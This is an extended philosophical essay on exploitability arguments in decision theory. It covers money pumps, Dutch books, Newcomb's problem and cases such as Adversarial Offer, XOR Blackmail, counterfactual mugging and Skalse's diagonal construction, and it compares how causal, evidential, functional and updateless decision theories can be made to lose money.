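# Exploitability as a test of decision theories when every theory can be made to lose

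## What an exploitability argument is meant to show

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she does not know what will follow from each of her options. Several theories give competing answers, but they agree about nearly all everyday choices, so those choices do little to show which theory is right. Philosophers have therefore looked for harder tests, including exploitability. In an exploitability argument, a critic describes a set of offers and shows that anyone who follows a given theory will accept them and end up poorer. The critic concludes that the theory is not a correct account of rational choice. In the examples below, money stands for whatever the agent cares about, and each extra dollar matters to her as much as the last.

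### Newcomb's problem and the theories it divides

Much of the dispute goes back to a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, Newcomb's problem. An agent stands before two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast what she would do. If he expected her to take only the opaque box, he put the million in it; if he expected her to take both, he left it empty. She knows all of this. (A predictor, here and later, is anyone who arranges payoffs in the light of a forecast of the agent's choice, or of what a given theory recommends.)

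Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Every theory in this family weighs outcomes by probabilities that depend on the act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that CDT takes this dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the boxes, so CDT holds fixed her probability *p* that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and two-boxing 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever *p* is.

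According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that has the best expected outcome conditional on her performing it. In Newcomb's problem, the million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, because taking one box is good evidence that the predictor foresaw it. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, calculates that if the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing has an expected return of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

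*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed a third view, functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it is computed. The paper compares this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 though neither affects the other. A good predictor has in effect already run the agent's calculation, so when she imagines two-boxing she must also imagine that he foresaw it and left the opaque box empty. She therefore takes one box. FDT differs from EDT in a case where a lesion both gives people a taste for smoking and causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, a follower of EDT abstains because smoking would be bad news. A follower of FDT smokes because a lesion computes nothing and so does not depend on her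 decision in the way that a forecast does.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is closely related to FDT. Its follower chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make, and judges it as she would have before observing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred version of FDT also ranges over policies. This matters when both boxes are transparent and the predictor supplies the million only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Followers of CDT and EDT would take both boxes, so they almost never see the million, while followers of FDT and UDT would leave the thousand and almost always see it. Some find it perverse to leave the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that followers of CDT and EDT would themselves commit to one-boxing if they had notice in time. If binding oneself to an act is rational, they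 argue, so is predictably acting as though one had.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

Philosophers and economists were testing preferences and beliefs for exploitability before any of these theories existed. A money pump is a series of trades that leads someone with badly structured preferences to pay for what she could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a newly appointed academic who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps she holds her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

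An agent who foresees the whole scheme can defeat this version by stopping partway. Gustafsson therefore has the exploiter ask for the money first. The academic may pay a small fee now, keep the full professorship, and end the bargaining. If she declines, the dean will offer the associate post, and if she declines that too, he will offer the assistant post. She reasons backwards. At the last step she would take the assistant post over the full professorship. Knowing this, she would take the associate post at the step before. So at the start she is choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus the fee. She prefers the full professorship by more than the fee, so she pays. She does so even though she foresees every offer and could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three.

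A Dutch book is the corresponding trap for degrees of belief, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent by her own probabilities but together guarantee her a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example: someone who believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51 will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. She spends $1.02 and gets back exactly $1. The encyclopedia's longer article on the subject states the general result that whenever someone's betting rates break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those rates guarantees one side a net loss.

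Dutch books and money pumps have been used to defend most of expected utility theory, which holds that a rational agent ranks uncertain prospects by their probability-weighted value. Dutch books support the probabilities. For preferences, Gustafsson claims compelling money pumps for three axioms: completeness (the agent can rank any two prospects), transitivity (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C) and independence (mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers). For continuity, which rules out infinitely large gaps in value between prospects, he finds only something close to a money pump. CDT, EDT and FDT are all versions of expected utility theory that differ over which probabilities to use, which explains why critics have used the same kind of argument in the dispute between them. In *Extracting Money from Causal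 Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) remark that it would be odd to accept Dutch book arguments for expected utility but not apply them to the choice between its versions.

### The argument, premise by premise

Stripped of its particular boxes and contracts, the argument against a theory X runs as follows.

1. In some possible situation, followers of X would accept a certain set of offers.
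2. Accepting those offers leaves them worse off.
3. A rational agent would not end up worse off in this way.
4. So X is false.

Checking premise 1 means working out what X recommends, subject to one condition. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance and that the exploiter use no information she lacks, because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a failure of reason. This condition is hard to meet when the exploiter is a predictor, who seems to know what the agent will do before she does. Oesterheld and Conitzer address this in their own case by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside, so that buyer and seller know the same amount about the contents.

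Premise 2 is ambiguous because it does not specify what the agent is worse off than. She may be outperformed, meaning that she ends with less than the follower of some other theory would get in the same problem. Or she may suffer a voluntary loss, meaning that she ends worse off than she began although an available option would have cost her nothing. The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem is outperformed, but she gains $1,000 and so suffers no voluntary loss.

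The argument depends on premise 3, and in particular on the words "in this way". If "way" is left open, and for every theory there is some set of offers that leaves its followers worse off, then premises 1 and 2 hold of every theory. The argument then refutes all of them, including whichever one the critic favours, if premise 3 is true, and none of them if it is false. In both cases it gives no reason to prefer X to its rival Y. To give one, it needs a further premise, which its users seldom write down, that some rival theory does not leave its followers open to such losses.

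A rival can easily avoid the one set of offers that traps X. A person who refuses every trade on principle is safe from the dean, but her rule is not a theory of rational choice. The critic needs a rival whose followers avoid losses of the same kind in *every* problem, or at least in every problem that counts. For some kinds of loss no such rival exists. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who pays its followers and punishes everyone else. In that problem, its followers do better than followers of CDT, EDT and FDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the same construction works against any theory, because one can always describe a problem that pays people for using a different one. Being outperformed in some problem therefore doesn't count against any theory in particular.

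Defenders of money pumps have faced the same difficulty. Some critics object that the pumps prove too much, since an infinite series of trades can exploit even agents who conform perfectly to expected utility theory. Gustafsson answers that such agents can avoid exploitation by using foresight. He needs an answer, because otherwise his money pumps would count against expected utility theory, which they are meant to support.

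### Why Newcomb's problem did not settle it

One-boxers have a blunt version of the argument. They get millions and two-boxers get thousands, so if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? This version takes its name from *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, a short 1981 paper by Lewis, himself a two-boxer.

Wells distinguishes two ways of making the argument precise. The first defines a rational option as the one with the highest expected return. But that expected return is the option's evidential value, so this version assumes what CDT's defenders deny. The better version infers that one-boxers choose rationally and two-boxers do not, because this best explains why one-boxers end up richer on average.

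James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), disputed the explanation. His two-boxer, Rachel, tells the one-boxer, Irene, that she isn't rich because she is not the kind of person for whom the predictor sets out a million. The most she could have got was a thousand dollars, and she got it. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel admits that she does, but says she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". The two women faced different options, so comparing their winnings does not show who chose better. *Decision theory and "winning"*, a draft for an online FAQ, distinguishes the winning decision from the winning type of agent.

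Wells supports the reply with a parallel case in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. A blue-eyed man who takes only the opaque box every month grows far richer than a green-eyed man who takes both. He is richer because of his eyes, and he gives up $1,000 each time by leaving the other box. Wells thinks comparisons of wealth do reveal rationality when everyone has the same opportunities, as when a fair coin settles what each person's box contains.

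One-boxers can resist the parallel, since nobody gets blue eyes by deciding to, whereas anyone disposed to take one box gets the million. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, whom the same FAQ draft quotes, also argue that if everyone knows beforehand that one strategy does better on average, it is rational to play it. But one-boxers need some limit on comparisons too. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer and a two-boxer have both played a transparent version of the game in which their left-hand box was visibly empty. A third player, Fred, saw a million in his, took that box alone, and left a thousand dollars behind. Fred ended up richer than the one-boxer, but she insists that he chose badly and that his riches don't count against her because he had different evidence. Both sides therefore accept that only like cases can be compared, and they disagree about which cases are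 alike.

Lewis himself called the dispute a standoff. He asked whether a predictor could leave the million only for people he expects to choose *irrationally by EDT's standard*, and showed that this is impossible in the two-box set-up. Suppose one-boxing were the irrational choice. The million would then go to predicted one-boxers, so one-boxing would be excellent evidence of a million and hence rational by EDT's standard. Supposing that two-boxing is irrational leads to the same contradiction. If the two choices were tied, the predictor would never leave a million, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000, so they would not be tied. Two-boxers can therefore consistently say that the predictor rewards irrationality, while one-boxers can consistently deny that any predictor could do so except by surprise.

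Oesterheld and Conitzer concluded that critics of CDT needed a case in which its follower voluntarily loses money. Newcomb's problem is not directly such a case, because a follower of CDT can foresee that the opaque box will be empty for her and so will not pay more than $1,000 to play. If she lost money in a problem where she could have declined to play, Joyce's reply would no longer help her, because the better option was available and she turned it down. Such a case would also matter more in practice. A two-boxer can dismiss the missing million as a curiosity because hardly anyone expects to meet Newcomb's predictor, but if sellers can profit from followers of CDT, they have a reason to look for them. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who predicts which box a buyer will choose and makes an average profit of 25 cents per sale.

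They also hold that rewarding people for using some other theory gives no general way to make people lose voluntarily. That leaves open whether some theory is safe from voluntary loss. EDT has also been the target of such arguments. Conitzer published a Dutch book against certain followers of EDT in 2015, and Wells describes a problem in which followers of CDT and EDT have equal opportunities but, he argues, EDT's followers end up poorer. If every theory loses somewhere, which form of the test can still distinguish between theories?

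## How each main theory loses, and what holds for every theory

For each main family of decision theories, critics have a case in which its followers hand over money and seem to get nothing for it. The cases work in quite different ways, and in each one followers of the other families keep their money. A single general construction works against every theory, but it shows less than the slogan "every theory is exploitable" suggests.

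### Causal decision theory and Adversarial Offer

The seller who makes an average of 25 cents per sale from followers of CDT offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted his choice and put $3 into each box she expected him not to buy, so both boxes contain money if she expected him to buy neither. Buyer and seller agree that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this problem Adversarial Offer.

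A follower of CDT reasons that the money is already in place and that his choice cannot move it, so he estimates how likely each box is to be full without taking into account which one he is about to buy. Let *p₀*, *p₁* and *p₂* be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy nothing, the first box and the second box, respectively. These add up to 1. The seller filled each box unless she expected him to buy it, so he thinks the first is full with probability *p₀* + *p₂* and the second with probability *p₀* + *p₁*. These two probabilities add up to 1 + *p₀*, which is at least 1, so they cannot both be below one half. So whatever he believes about the seller, he thinks at least one box is at least 50% likely to hold $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he buys it and expects to gain at least $0.50.

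But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted it and left that box empty. The box holds 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so he loses an average of $0.25 on each $1 purchase. A follower of EDT declines to buy because she considers the chance that a box is full *given that she buys it*, which is 25%. A follower of FDT also declines, because she thinks the seller's prediction depends on the output of her decision procedure.

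The buyer knows this too. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box in his hands is probably empty, and he knew beforehand that he would. Changing his plan doesn't help. If he becomes sure that he will buy the first box, the second is at least 75% likely to be full, and he would expect a profit of at least $1.25 from buying it instead. If he becomes sure that he will buy neither, each box is at least 75% likely to be full, and walking away looks like a mistake. Decision theorists call an option ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who is sure he will take it. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable.

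The buyer might do better by tossing a coin to choose a box. If the seller cannot predict the coin, the buyer picks a full box at least half the time and makes $0.50 or more on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore begin by assuming that he has no such coin, but they argue that giving him one would not save orthodox CDT. Its followers never strictly prefer tossing a coin to buying whichever box looks better, so some of them will never toss one. Also, if the seller can see the buyer reach for a coin and empties both boxes when he does, the buyer has a causal reason not to use the coin and faces the original problem again.

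Another defence appeals to risk aversion. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, discusses a similar case, Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's Frustrater. The agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. If the predictor expected her to take one box, he put the whole $100 in the other; if he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. On the usual version of CDT she never takes the envelope, because she always values at least one box at $50 or more. Solomon points out that this assumes she is risk-neutral. If she gives less weight to the chance of better outcomes, for instance by squaring their probabilities, then for some beliefs about the predictor she values each box at $31.25 and takes the envelope.

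The same adjustment can lead a cautious buyer to refuse both boxes in Adversarial Offer. But he is safe only while he is unsure what the seller expected. If he becomes confident that she expected him to refuse, he must think both boxes are probably full, and buying one then looks attractive despite his caution. Solomon similarly concedes that anyone sure enough that the predictor expected her to take the envelope will prefer a box.

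### Evidential decision theory and XOR Blackmail

The standard case against EDT used to be the smoking lesion, but it works only if the smoker is uncertain about her own desires. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, prefer a case called XOR Blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein had published in 2015. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether the rumour is true. A greedy predictor with a reputation for accuracy and honesty finds out, and he also predicts how she would respond to a letter from him. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true:

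- the rumour is false, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter; or
- the rumour is true, and she will not pay.

The letter states this condition. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", which holds when exactly one of two statements is true.)

Suppose the letter arrives and the homeowner follows EDT. If she pays, the letter can be true only if she has no termites, so paying indicates a loss of $1,000. If she refuses, the letter can be true only if she has termites, so refusing indicates a loss of $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so she pays.

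Her payment does nothing about termites, however. They were in the house or not before the predictor wrote. What her readiness to pay does affect is when she hears from him:

| | Termites (probability *t*) | No termites (probability 1 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

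A person who would pay loses 1,000,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*) dollars on average, while a person who would refuse loses 1,000,000*t* dollars. The payer therefore loses (1 − *t*) × $1,000 more on average, which is $990 if one house in a hundred has termites.

Followers of CDT refuse to pay because paying cannot cause the house to be sound. Followers of FDT refuse because the homeowner's decision affects whether the predictor writes to her, but not whether she has termites. Yudkowsky describes the scheme from the predictor's side in *Termite dilemma*, a page on the online forum LessWrong. The predictor can look for sound buildings whose owners follow EDT and write to all of them, and every letter will be true. Owners who would refuse hear from him only if they have termites, so for them the letter is a free warning.

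A defender of EDT can reply that we should compare only people who have received the letter. Among them, the payers have each lost $1,000 and the refusers $1,000,000. That is correct, but it leaves out the refusers with sound houses, who never got a letter. The homeowner would also agree with the critics before any letter arrives. At that point, a decision to refuse all such letters is no evidence of termites, so by EDT she should bind herself to refuse, though once she has the letter, EDT recommends paying.

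EDT can cost its followers money even without an outside predictor. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a prisoner, John, whose captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, he sees a light in each of two rounds, and his memory is erased between them. In each round, the light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it will be red in any later round. He is certain that he always makes the same decision on seeing red, and he now sees red.

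If John doesn't pay, he should think torture 90% likely. If he pays and both lights are red, the later one means nothing and the chance of torture is still 90%. If he pays and the first light was green and this is the second, the two signals cancel out and the chance is 50%. He can't tell which of these is true, so his probability of torture given that he pays lies between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore better news, and by EDT he should pay, although he knows that the coin has already landed and that paying won't protect him. Followers of CDT and FDT would keep the dollar. The argument depends on a disputed question about what people should believe when they don't know what time it is. On one rival view, which Isaacs and Levinstein discuss, paying brings no good news and the argument fails.

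### Updateless theories and counterfactual mugging

A follower of an updateless theory chooses a whole policy in advance, so critics look for a policy that does well on average but loses in the situation the agent actually faces. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) gives an example. Omega, this literature's usual name for a reliable and completely honest predictor, tells an agent that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, so he is asking her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if she is someone who would pay on tails.

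Followers of CDT and EDT keep their money because the coin has already landed, and handing over $100 would neither cause a gain nor be evidence of one. A follower of UDT chooses the policy that would have looked best before the toss. Refusing has an expected value of $0 and paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so she pays.

Whether this loss is voluntary depends on when we start measuring. If we start when Omega makes his request, she ends $100 poorer although refusing would have cost nothing. If we start before the toss, she had a policy with an expected value of $4,950 and was unlucky. In the honest version of the problem, Omega pays out far more than he collects on average, whereas in Adversarial Offer and XOR Blackmail somebody profits on average and so has a reason to look for victims.

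That changes if the mugger is lying. A stranger who tossed no coin, and who would never have paid anyone $10,000, can tell her the same story and take her $100. Suppose she thinks that he is honest with probability *q*, and otherwise a swindler who asks everybody and pays nobody. Her policy of paying is then worth 4,950*q* − 100(1 − *q*) dollars, which is positive whenever *q* is above about 2%. So she may pay a man whom she is 98% sure is a fraud. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and people make similar bets when they buy long-shot investments. Still, followers of CDT and EDT would not lose the $100, because they refuse to pay even when the story is true.

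Some people who accept the original argument are less comfortable when Omega keeps coming back. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case where he returns every week and appeals to the same coin toss each time. After a hundred weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world that never came about. Under the usual assumptions, a UDT agent keeps paying forever.

### Skalse's construction against any theory

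In each of these cases, the critic had to find a weak point in a particular theory. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a method that needs no such search. It applies to any theory, here called XDT. An agent may take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The person who sets up the problem works out what XDT recommends *in this very problem*. If XDT permits taking the opaque box, he leaves it empty. Otherwise he puts $2,000 in it. The agent knows all this. A problem like this, whose payoffs are set to penalize whatever the theory under test recommends in that problem, may be called a diagonal problem.

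Skalse assumes that an acceptable theory always permits at least one option. This leaves three cases:

| What XDT permits | Opaque box holds | A follower of XDT gets | A follower of a suitable rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | Nothing | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000 |

If XDT permits only one of the boxes, a suitable rival is a theory that recommends the other, and its followers end up $1,000 richer. If XDT permits either box, it might also allow the agent to choose at random. Suppose it lets her take the opaque box with some probability *p* greater than zero. Then it permits taking the opaque box, so the box is empty, and she gets 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars on average. Followers of a rival theory that recommends only the transparent box get $1,000 every time.

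This last case is a little weaker than the others, because a follower of XDT who happens to take the transparent box does as well as the rival. But this is luck, since taking the empty box is equally permissible under XDT. Adding a clause to XDT that settles the choice in this problem would make it a new theory, and Skalse's recipe generates a new problem for that theory.

The person filling the box only has to work out what XDT advises, which must be possible if anyone can follow it. He doesn't have to forecast what a particular person will do, as Newcomb's predictor must, and one can doubt whether anybody could do that reliably. If the advice depends on the agent's prior probabilities, he can choose a prior and work out what XDT permits for people who hold it. He can do all this before he knows who will turn up or which theory they follow.

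Joyce's defence of two-boxing does not help XDT here. His two-boxer, Rachel, could say that she was never offered the million, but everyone who faces Skalse's problem finds the same boxes with the same contents, so a follower of XDT could have got the larger sum by taking the other box. The problem also differs from the one that pays people for following alphabetical decision theory, because the payoff here depends only on which box the agent takes. Skalse considers the reply that followers of XDT and of its rival face different problems, because each knows her own theory and so they have different beliefs about the opaque box.

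Suppose the designer of XDT knows that this problem is coming. Her best option is to recommend taking only the transparent box. Her followers will then get $1,000, whereas any other advice might leave them with nothing. They will also be able to work out that the box they leave behind contains $2,000. Any one of them would benefit from taking it, but the money would not be there if XDT permitted taking it.

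One theory can outperform another in problems less contrived than diagonal problems. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of a version of CDT that Gallow defends. A player sees how a fair coin lands and then announces "Up" or "Down". An opponent, who has predicted her plan, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. If it landed heads, any sensible player says "Up", which pays 400 if the opponent guesses wrong and 40 if he guesses right, while "Down" pays nothing. The theories disagree about what she should say if it landed tails.

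On tails, a follower of EDT says "Down" because she gets 44 if she says "Down" and the opponent foresaw it, but an average of only 34 if she says "Up" and he foresaw that. Since she says "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails, her opponent can always tell how the coin landed, and she averages 42 over the whole game. Gallow's rule also considers what she would get from each announcement if the opponent had foreseen the other one, and on these payoffs it favours "Up". Its follower says "Up" however the coin lands, so the opponent has to guess how it landed, and she averages 127.

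Weatherson then varies the payoff of 400. If it were below 60, EDT's followers would do better on average, though both theories would give the same advice as before. So the winner depends on a number that doesn't affect either theory's advice at the only point where they disagree. He concludes that for almost any two theories there are cases in which each does better than the other. The follower of EDT makes 42 in this game and never loses money.

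Skalse's result resembles a theorem in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) that no decision algorithm always meets a particular standard of optimal choice. The paper compares this to the no-free-lunch theorems about machine learning, which suggest that no single property distinguishes good learning algorithms from bad ones. On this view, one can at best design an algorithm that meets the standard often.

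### A diagonal problem with a free exit

In all of these general results, one agent merely does worse than another, whereas the buyer in Adversarial Offer voluntarily loses money on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer noted that rewarding people for using another theory gives no general way to make someone lose money she could have kept.

We can test this by changing Skalse's problem so that the agent can decline for free. A seller offers a single sealed box for $1. She has worked out what XDT recommends in this problem and put $3 in the box only if XDT recommends declining. The agent knows this.

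If XDT permits buying the box, the box is empty, and a follower who buys it loses a dollar. If XDT recommends declining, the box holds $3, so a follower who declines gains nothing, while someone who ignores XDT and buys the box makes $2. XDT therefore either exposes its followers to a voluntary loss or does worse than a rival theory, though in the second case its followers lose no money.

FDT recommends declining. Its follower asks what would happen if her decision procedure output "buy". The seller worked through the same procedure, so the box would be empty and she would lose $1. If the procedure output "decline", she would lose nothing. A follower of EDT who is sure that she follows EDT also declines, because her buying the box would be evidence that EDT permits it and hence that the box is empty. She has to reason this way before she is certain of the result. Once she is certain that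 the box is full and that she will decline, it is unclear what her buying it would indicate, and defenders of EDT need a further rule to settle this. Both followers lose nothing but forgo a $2 profit.

The same reasoning covers any diagonal problem with a free exit. The person who sets up the problem can make every option except the exit lose money if the theory recommends it. He can't do this to the exit, because leaving is free by definition. So a theory is safe in all such problems if it recommends leaving whenever its advice to stay would cost its followers money.

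CDT, however, gives no stable advice about the sealed box. Let *c* be the agent's probability that the box is full. Her choice can't affect what is in it, so buying is worth 3*c* − 1 dollars, and she should buy if *c* is greater than one third. If she concludes that CDT recommends declining, then the box must be full, so buying is worth $2 and CDT recommends buying. If she concludes that CDT recommends buying, then the box must be empty, so buying would cost her a dollar and CDT recommends declining. If *c* is exactly one third, CDT permits either option. But the box must be empty if CDT permits buying, so *c* should have been zero.

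Some causal decision theorists have an account of what to do when a choice undermines itself in this way. Soares and Levinstein describe Joyce's version with a story in which Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for her there. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and each city looks safer as soon as she leans towards the other. On Joyce's account, she treats her own leanings as evidence, adjusts her probabilities, and repeats this until they settle. They settle when she is 50.05% confident that she will stay. The two options then look equally good, and Joyce allows her to take either.

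This does not help with the sealed box, where deliberation settles at *c* equal to one third. At that point CDT permits buying, so the seller leaves the box empty, and any follower who buys loses a dollar. In practice the agent has to stop deliberating somewhere. If she stops with *c* above one third, she buys an empty box, and if she stops below it, she declines a full one and keeps her dollar only because she was wrong about what was inside.

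This also explains why Adversarial Offer has two boxes. A follower of CDT offered a single box may keep her money by thinking it is probably empty. With two boxes, she knows that the seller always fills at least one. If she thinks one is probably empty, she must think the other is probably full, so she always finds a box worth buying.

### What "every theory is exploitable" means

Skalse's argument supports the claim that, for any theory that always permits at least one option, there is a problem, with the same boxes for everybody, in which following the theory does not guarantee as much money as following some other theory would. The other theory need not be better, because it has a diagonal problem of its own. Being outperformed also does not imply that an exploiter can make the followers of every theory pay for something they could have refused for free. As the sealed box shows, they can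 sometimes refuse. Concluding that an agent who is outperformed also loses money requires a further assumption about the exploiter or the agent.

One possible assumption is that the exploiter deceives the agent. Anyone who believes a seller's false statement that a box contains $3 will pay $1 for it, whatever their decision theory. The dishonest mugger also relies on deception, though his lie works only on people who would have paid an honest mugger. We learn little about decision theories from such losses. The deception also breaks Gustafsson's rule that a fair exploiter may use no information that the agent lacks.

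Another is that the agent's reasoning ability is limited. A follower of FDT declines the sealed box because she recognises that the seller's calculation is her own. Suppose the seller truthfully tells her only that the box is full if a certain long computation outputs zero. The computation is in fact a disguised version of her own decision procedure applied to this offer, and it outputs zero if she declines. She doesn't recognise it and has no time to run it, so she gives it a 50% chance of outputting zero. The box then seems worth $1.50, so she pays $1 for it, and it is empty. An exploiter could do this to a follower of any theory who can't recognise the computation. Whether this breaks Gustafsson's rule is debatable, because the agent had all the facts she needed to work out the computation's result, and the seller's only advantage was having worked it out.

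Limited reasoning creates a different difficulty for updateless theories. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes a version of the weekly mugging in which Omega replaces the coin with a binary digit of a mathematical constant. The digit could never have been different, but an agent who didn't know it at the outset can still treat both values as possible when she chooses her policy. If she sticks to that policy, she will keep paying long after she has learned the digit.

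The remaining assumption is that the agent sees things differently at different times. Before the letter comes in XOR Blackmail, the homeowner wants to be someone who refuses to pay, but afterwards she doesn't. A follower of CDT will pay in advance to avoid being shown the two boxes in Adversarial Offer, since she knows she would buy one. Isaacs and Levinstein give an example for EDT, which they call Optional Newcomb. It is Newcomb's problem, except that the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. A follower of EDT knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that the predictor will have foreseen this and probably left the opaque box empty. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and probably find a million in it, so she pays the dollar. She still expects to come out far ahead, but she could have saved the dollar if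 she had trusted herself to take one box after looking.

A follower of UDT keeps that dollar. Her policy is to take one box whether or not she has seen inside, so the experimenters have nothing to sell her. But she also hands Omega $100 when the coin lands tails, because in both cases she will not let what she has learned change her policy.

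## Sure losses, expected losses and predictable losses

Followers of CDT and EDT both pay to avoid some choices. Critics excuse some of these payments and treat others as proof of irrationality, often because some losses are certain and others only likely. Judging these criticisms requires exact definitions of each kind of loss, including whose probabilities it uses.

An agent suffers a *sure loss* when some available alternative would have left her better off in every state she thinks possible. The person who buys two bets at 51 cents each suffers one, because she ends up two cents poorer whether the statement is true or false and could have refused both bets. To show that an agent suffers a sure loss, a critic needs to know which states she thinks possible, but not how probable she thinks each one is.

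An *expected loss* is a loss on average under a stated probability function. The buyer in Adversarial Offer expects a gain if he uses the probabilities he holds before taking account of his own choice, but a loss if he uses his probabilities given that he buys. CDT and EDT differ on which probabilities he should use.

A *predictable loss* is one that people can foresee from the theory and the problem, even if the theory's valuation of the options at the moment of choice does not include it. The relevant probabilities are those of an onlooker who forecasts the agent's choice like any other event. The agent can take the same view of herself before and after she chooses. The buyer in Adversarial Offer does this when he admits that his box is probably empty.

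Oesterheld and Conitzer think that a sure loss is a stronger objection to a decision theory than an expected loss, because CDT and EDT disagree about what "expectation" means. We can recognize a sure loss, such as paying 20 cents for nothing, without a theory of expectation.

This agreement has limits. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing yields $1,000 less than two-boxing in every state, so it is a sure loss if the options are compared state by state. One-boxers reject this comparison because someone who takes both boxes is probably not in the state with the million. The two sides agree only if the alternative would have left the agent with the same known sum in every state, as refusing both 51-cent bets would have. I call this a sure loss *against a fixed sum*.

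### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday

If the seller in Adversarial Offer could predict perfectly, every purchase would be a sure loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a sure loss without perfect prediction. They first considered letting the buyer return his box for a small fee, since he regrets the purchase as soon as he makes it. But a buyer who foresees that he will return the box may not buy it, so they put the extra choice before the purchase, in a problem they call Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out.

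The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that he can pay $0.20 to avoid the offer. She has not tried to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

A buyer who follows CDT knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, though he may not know which one. He treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it, as an onlooker would. He therefore pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid the purchase. This is a sure loss of $0.20 relative to a fixed sum, because he would have kept all his money in every state if he had refused both offers.

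He would also pay on Monday if he followed EDT that day but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday, because he would make the same calculation. If the seller expects him to buy a box on Tuesday, she hopes he will turn down Monday's offer, because she would rather have an average of 25 cents than a certain 20. Paying on Monday is a sensible response to a bad prospect, and the prospect is bad only because of what he will do on Tuesday, so the sure loss results from the predictable one.

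Oesterheld and Conitzer call the scheme a Dutch book, which requires that the bookie not know more than the agent. The scheme meets this condition because the outside predictor described earlier, who fills the boxes for the seller, does not trade, though he knows more than either buyer or seller. The seller's 20 cents on Monday doesn't depend on what is in the boxes anyway.

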